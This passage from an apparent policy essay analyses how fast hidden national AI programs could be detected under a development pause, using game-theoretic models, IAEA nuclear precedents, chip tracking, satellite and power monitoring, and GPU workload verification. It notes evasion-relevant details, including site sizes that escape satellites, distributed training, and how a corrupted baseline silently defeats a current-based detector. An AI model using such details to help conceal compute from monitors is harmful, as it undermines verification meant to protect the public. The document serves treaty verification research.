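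Early in the pause, a follower that starts a hidden program just after one yearly review could catch up before the next, however accurate the reviews are. Pooling evidence over a review period therefore helps only when that period is much shorter than the time a hidden program needs to win.

A detection standard fixed at the start of the agreement can also become obsolete. Suppose the parties promise to find any hidden program within a year. In Gan's example, a program launched in month 12 catches up after 8.6 months. If inspectors found it after ten months, they would meet the standard and still be too late. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart, or additional safeguards.

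The parties could save time by preparing to restart while they check the evidence. Suppose confirmation takes three months and a restart takes two. With Gan's numbers, cooperation would last less than a month into the pause if the steps happen one after the other, but until about month 7 if they happen at the same time. But after a false alarm, an innocent party would see its rival assembling researchers and chips, and might begin to do the same.

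### Deterring an attempt and preventing success

At Gan's minimum monitoring rate, a hidden program launched at the start of the pause would have a 68 percent chance of reaching breakout. The agreement is safe only because neither country, given its assumed payoffs, has a reason to try. Preventing success is a more demanding aim. To keep the chance of a successful breakout at or below β, the countries need

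m ≥ ln(1/β)/w.

If a hidden program needs 12 months to succeed, limiting its chance of success to 10 percent requires 0.19 findings a month, or an average detection lag of 5.2 months. That rate is six times what deterrence requires. It would cost each country 5.2, while the whole agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The most monitoring the countries will pay for is 0.056 findings a month, which would still let 51 percent of hidden programs succeed.

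Deterrence depends on what the would-be cheater wants and believes, and the other side can only guess at these. A government that valued strategic control at 8 instead of 4 would comply only if it faced at least a 50 percent chance of timely discovery. If its rival had set monitoring at the 32 percent that deters an ordinary government, it would cheat and probably win. The same could happen if a government overestimated its ability to hide, or if an agency started a program without its leaders' approval. If there is a 10 percent chance of facing a government that cheats regardless, the overall chance of a successful breakout is about 7 percent with 32 percent monitoring and 1 percent with monitoring that stops nine programs in ten.

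Harsher punishment helps deter cheating but doesn't help stop a program once it starts. If the response went beyond resuming the race, for example with sanctions that cut the cheater's payoff from 1 to 0, a 22 percent chance of timely discovery would be enough to deter cheating. But if the parties then cut monitoring to that level, a program launched anyway would succeed 78 percent of the time instead of 68.

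A longer response window helps with both aims because the monitoring rate each requires is inversely proportional to the window's length. In Gan's calibration, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's discoveries, for instance through better security, extends it to 14.9 months. But even with 14.9 months to respond, limiting successful breakouts to 10 percent would require a monitoring rate of 0.15 findings a month, nearly three times the rate the countries would pay for.

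## How quickly a hidden AI program might be found

In Gan's model, countries take 18 months on average to find a hidden program with the most monitoring they will pay for. No government has yet had to search for one under an agreement, so nobody knows whether real monitors would be faster or slower. The closest experience comes from nuclear weapons, where inspectors have worked to explicit deadlines for decades and several states have still run secret programs.

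### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons. Its standard agreement aims at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of that material (Larrimore 2012, *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*). The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Whether detection is timely depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

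| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The last column gives the IAEA's long-standing goals for how soon inspections should reveal a sudden diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule behind them, that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The one-month goal for weapon-ready metal doesn't meet this rule, because it is at least three times the conversion time. However, the conversion times are for a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs. They also exclude transport and final assembly, so a real bomb would usually take longer.

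The IAEA's sampling plans have typically aimed for a 90 percent chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material and a 50 or 20 percent chance for the rest, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. A monitor with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a likelihood ratio of 18, which would support a payoff of 1.94 out of 2 in the running example. The IAEA makes no such calculation. It calls the level of deterrence essentially non-quantifiable and assumes only that better detection deters more.

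An AI agreement could use this method by replacing the significant quantity with an amount of computing power and the conversion time with the time to breakout. But nuclear conversion times depend on chemistry and metalworking, so they barely change from one decade to the next, whereas the time to breakout in Gan's example falls from 12 months to 5.7 months within two years.

### How long secret nuclear programs lasted

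The timeliness goals mainly concern material that a state has declared. Undeclared programs have lasted much longer.

| Program | Work began | Came to light | Approximate lag | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | about 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Inspections with special powers after the Gulf War |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | about 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An exiled opposition group |
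| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | about 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | An announcement by the United States, Britain and France |
| Syria's reactor near Deir ez-Zor | about 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Foreign intelligence |

The starting dates are approximate, and choosing a different one can change the lag a great deal. Iran began working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in about 1985, which was 17 years before Natanz was exposed. Western intelligence agencies also knew about Fordow for some time before their governments announced it.

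The table shows four discoveries in about 20 years of secret activity, or one for every five years a program runs (about 0.017 a month). The true rate is probably lower, because the table leaves out programs that nobody has found. One unknown program that had run for 20 years would halve the estimate. South Africa comes close to being such a case. According to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021), it dismantled its weapons program before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Other governments had suspected the program, but South Africa did not admit to having built bombs until 1993. The estimate may also be biased downward, since attempts that intelligence agencies stopped in their first months are less likely to have become famous.

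Routine inspections of declared sites exposed none of the four programs. Some of Iraq's secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research center that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. After discovering undeclared activities in some states, the IAEA started a program in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. That program led to a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

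A nuclear program could sometimes be stopped even after a long lag. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007, about six years after construction began but before the reactor had started up. Six years was soon enough because building a reactor and extracting plutonium from its fuel takes so long. The same delay would be five years too long for a hidden AI program that had to be stopped within one year.

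### Counting chips and looking for buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide AI inspection into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips reach monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a breach falls. The proposals they reviewed focus mostly on chips that are already monitored.

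New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centers for this reason. Chip accounting can also give the earliest warning, since auditors may notice a missing shipment before anyone trains a model with the chips.

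Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes large-scale smuggling that undermines US export controls and assesses whether chips could report their own location.

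Bookkeeping mistakes would produce false alarms. If records of 20.2 million chips were wrong by a tenth of a percent, about 20,000 chips would appear to be missing. An auditor could not tell from the total alone whether the gap came from a clerical error or a large hidden data center.

Satellites and electricity records offer a second way to search, which works well for large sites but poorly for small ones. The last column of the table shows how long a site would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit Scher and colleagues propose for training runs. The times are calculated for chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed.

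| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Hard to hide | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable unless someone conceals it | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Looks like many ordinary commercial buildings | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive from outside | 10 months |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Nothing distinctive from outside | 5 years |

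The last row shows why Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set the monitoring threshold at 16 chips. A group that stayed within that limit would need about five years for a single forbidden run. But the smallest site that satellites reliably find is about 600 times larger, so enforcement would depend on sales records and informants. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start regulating computing power at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

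The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin, coming from one open-source project in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a state conceals its sites, nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

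Power use is not a reliable way to distinguish AI from other activities. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little for a search based on electricity. Even above 10 megawatts, an analyst would have to sort through an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, as well as cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospital campuses. If an agency reviewed 1,000 candidate sites a year, wrongly suspected 2 percent of them, and had a 90 percent chance of spotting the one real hidden site, it would end up with about 21 suspects, 20 of them innocent. These methods can therefore give inspectors leads, but responding to an imagery finding alone would nearly always be a mistake.

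Large training runs also no longer have to happen in one place. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 20 groups of chips that exchanged only heavily compressed updates. It is far below the frontier, and nobody has shown that the method works with the thousands of groups a frontier run would need. If it does, it will be harder to judge what a state can train from the size of its largest building. But spreading a program across more sites also gives searchers more chances to find it. If each of 50 sites had an independent 5 percent chance of being discovered in a year, searchers would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one in that time.

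### Checking the work of declared chips

A party could also cheat with declared chips by training a forbidden model in a data center meant for other work. Monitors can react fastest in this case because they are already on site.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours. A detector trained only on readings from permitted work then checked for anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

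At that rate, each monitored chip would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, and a data center with 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 10 million. These figures are rough because the rate is estimated from a single alarm, but inspectors clearly could not treat every alarm as a breach. They could instead limit their response to alarms that persist or that a second test confirms. A detector that reacts within seconds leaves plenty of time for this, even if the response window is only a few months. Kimpson also found that the method fails if the recording of permitted work used for comparison is incomplete or corrupt, and that a corrupt recording can make it fail without warning. The parties would therefore have to supervise that recording closely.

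Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If they check one output in every 1,000, they have a 95 percent chance of catching an operator that has falsified 3,000. They would therefore expose a large breach sooner than a small one. However, they need access to the model and its inputs, which companies and governments will be reluctant to grant. Cryptography could reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system with which a company can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

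*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that none of these checks has to be perfect. A party to an agreement wants its cheating to stay secret, so a moderate chance of exposure can deter it if the consequences are serious enough. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objects that this works only "if a flag means cheating". That goes a little too far, because an inaccurate detector can still deter cheating, as in Green and Porter's cartel model, if the parties are willing to accept the harm its mistakes cause them.

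Most of these tools are still in development. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that they are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centers, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, estimates that monitoring equipment for data centers could be ready in one to two years. In an early test of one component, proving that a rack of chips had erased its memory took about 24 hours, which is too slow for frequent use.

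### Inspectors and insiders

To find undeclared sites, inspectors need to know where to go. If there were 1,000 plausible locations and inspectors visited 200 a year at random, they would take five years on average to reach any particular one, and even then they might not recognize what they saw. Tips reduce the wait far more than extra inspectors could. If tips narrowed the list to 50 locations, inspectors making the same number of visits would reach each one every three months.

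Inspections produce few false alarms, because a hall of undeclared chips running a training job is hard to mistake for permitted activity. Their main drawback is that arranging access takes a long time.

People inside a hidden program may report it. If 500 people work on it and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, the first report will take two years on average. With 100 people, it will take ten. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, and people with doubts may never join a secret program. Reports can also be mistaken or malicious, so someone has to check them. But an insider can explain what a program is for, which photographs of a building can't show.

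*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms and ranks them by an informal weighing of costs and benefits. One group is meant for covert projects and another for declared organizations that pose a high risk. A government would use several at once, since independent methods together find a program sooner than any one of them alone. If satellites alone would take five years on average to expose a program, chip accounting three, and insiders two, the three together would take about 11.6 months on average. But using more methods also produces more false leads, and the methods may all fail for the same reason, such as the program being very small.

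### Plan A's estimate of a covert project

The most detailed estimate for AI comes from the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, published with Plan A in July 2026. It considers a scenario in which China starts setting chips aside a year before the deal, and both China's effort and American enforcement are competently run. The supplement estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for any later detection.

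In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That is only 0.25% of the total, but five times the size at which Scher and colleagues consider a single data center hard to hide. The estimate also covers only unambiguous evidence. American officials might well have suspicions they could not prove, and the rules about false alarms matter most in that situation.

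A program this small would progress slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that once AI systems are speeding up their own development, AI research with a tenth of the computing power would go about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. About half of the world's chips in the scenario do AI research, so the covert project has 1/200 of the computing power of everyone else's research combined. If every further tenfold cut slowed research by the same factor, the project would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120 based on the interval. Work that would take the rest of the world six months would then take the project about 30 years, or nine years at the low end of that range. The AI Futures Project did not estimate the effect of cuts this deep, so these figures extrapolate far beyond its estimate.

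*Introducing Plan A* reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that the deal's monitors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a party using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is partly why Plan A ends the pause in 2040 instead of extending it indefinitely. By then, in the scenario, new tools such as lie detectors and privacy-preserving audits have made everyone very confident that no covert project exists. *Introducing Plan A* says that other countries would very likely have found a program of this size even without those tools, but expresses less confidence in this.

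Plan A's window is much longer than Gan's one year mainly because its hidden program has far fewer chips. But the longer window also depends on the program having to do most of its own research. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that presents Plan A, all AI research is public, so a covert project could use others' discoveries. It would gain even more by stealing a finished model. The AI Futures Project lists as open questions whether the parties could tell early on if such theft was preventable, and how much a hidden project could learn by training on another model's answers. It also says many on its team had different intuitions about covert projects and substantial uncertainty remains.

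### What transparency gives away

Faster detection usually requires more access, and access reveals things unrelated to compliance. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also expose weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer restraint.

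We can use Gan's model to estimate the size of this effect by treating the lost security as an extra cost of monitoring. If it added a third to what each country pays, the countries would buy less monitoring, and the critical window would lengthen from 6.9 months to 9.2. Cooperation would then end at about month 10 of the pause instead of month 19. A high enough added cost would prevent the agreement from starting.

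The problem is likely to be worse for AI than for missiles. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, so other states can count them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors have to enter the facility to find out which. AI data centers are large industrial sites, but like fermenters they have many uses, and the same chips may serve commercial customers, permitted research and intelligence agencies. An inspector who checks a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, or how a leading company trains its models.

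Daley argues that fixing one verification problem can make another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then point to the doubt and demand stricter checks, which require more access. Better analysis software may not help, because if it can spot a forbidden training run in a stream of data, it can also extract secrets from it. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might infer from the same data years later, with better tools.

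Arms control offers a precedent for how such disputes end. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt was acceptable. If each inspection had, say, a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret test, three would have caught a violator 49 percent of the time and seven 79 percent. Which of these was enough depended on what a violator stood to gain, which seismologists could not determine. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

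Daley thinks early research could ease the conflict, as does Harack (2025) in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Harack expects it to reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns. Daley wants monitoring tools whose output separates evidence of compliance from other information, with records that let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He also wants the two sides to test such tools together before they negotiate, as an international group of scientists did for two decades for the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI will not allow that much time, and he doubts that any tool could prevent all leaks to a determined state.

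Daley also thinks speed matters, because monitors who detect a forbidden run only after the operator has trained and copied the model provide "information, not a warning". Even if the data center is then shut down, nobody can be sure that every copy of the model has been found.

### Two detection rates and the response window

This calculation is illustrative, since no one has measured how quickly a hidden AI program would be found. The optimistic case assumes an average detection lag of 12 months, close to what the three methods above achieved together. The pessimistic case assumes five years, the average for the nuclear programs. In both cases, the other parties have the same chance of finding the program each month it stays hidden, and they need two months to respond once they find it. The table shows the chance that they respond before breakout.

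| Time to breakout | Optimistic (12 months on average) | Pessimistic (5 years on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 months (two years into Gan's pause) | 27% | 6% |
| 12 months (start of Gan's pause) | 57% | 15% |
| 10 years (roughly Plan A's estimate) | over 99% | 86% |

With Gan's payoffs, deterrence requires a 32 percent chance of timely discovery. The optimistic rate is enough at the start of the pause but not two years later. The pessimistic rate is enough only if breakout takes much longer than Gan assumes. Even the optimistic rate requires more monitoring than Gan's countries would pay for.

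If breakout takes ten years, either rate deters a government with Gan's payoffs or those of the running example. A government that valued victory far more might still cheat. Deterring it would require an average detection lag of at most 51 months if B is 11, and at most 26 months if B is 101.

A longer window also leaves time to deal with false alarms. Suppose the parties spent a year confirming each finding before responding. With ten years to breakout, the chance of a timely response in the pessimistic case would fall only from 86 to 83 percent. With a 12-month window, it would fall to zero at either rate.
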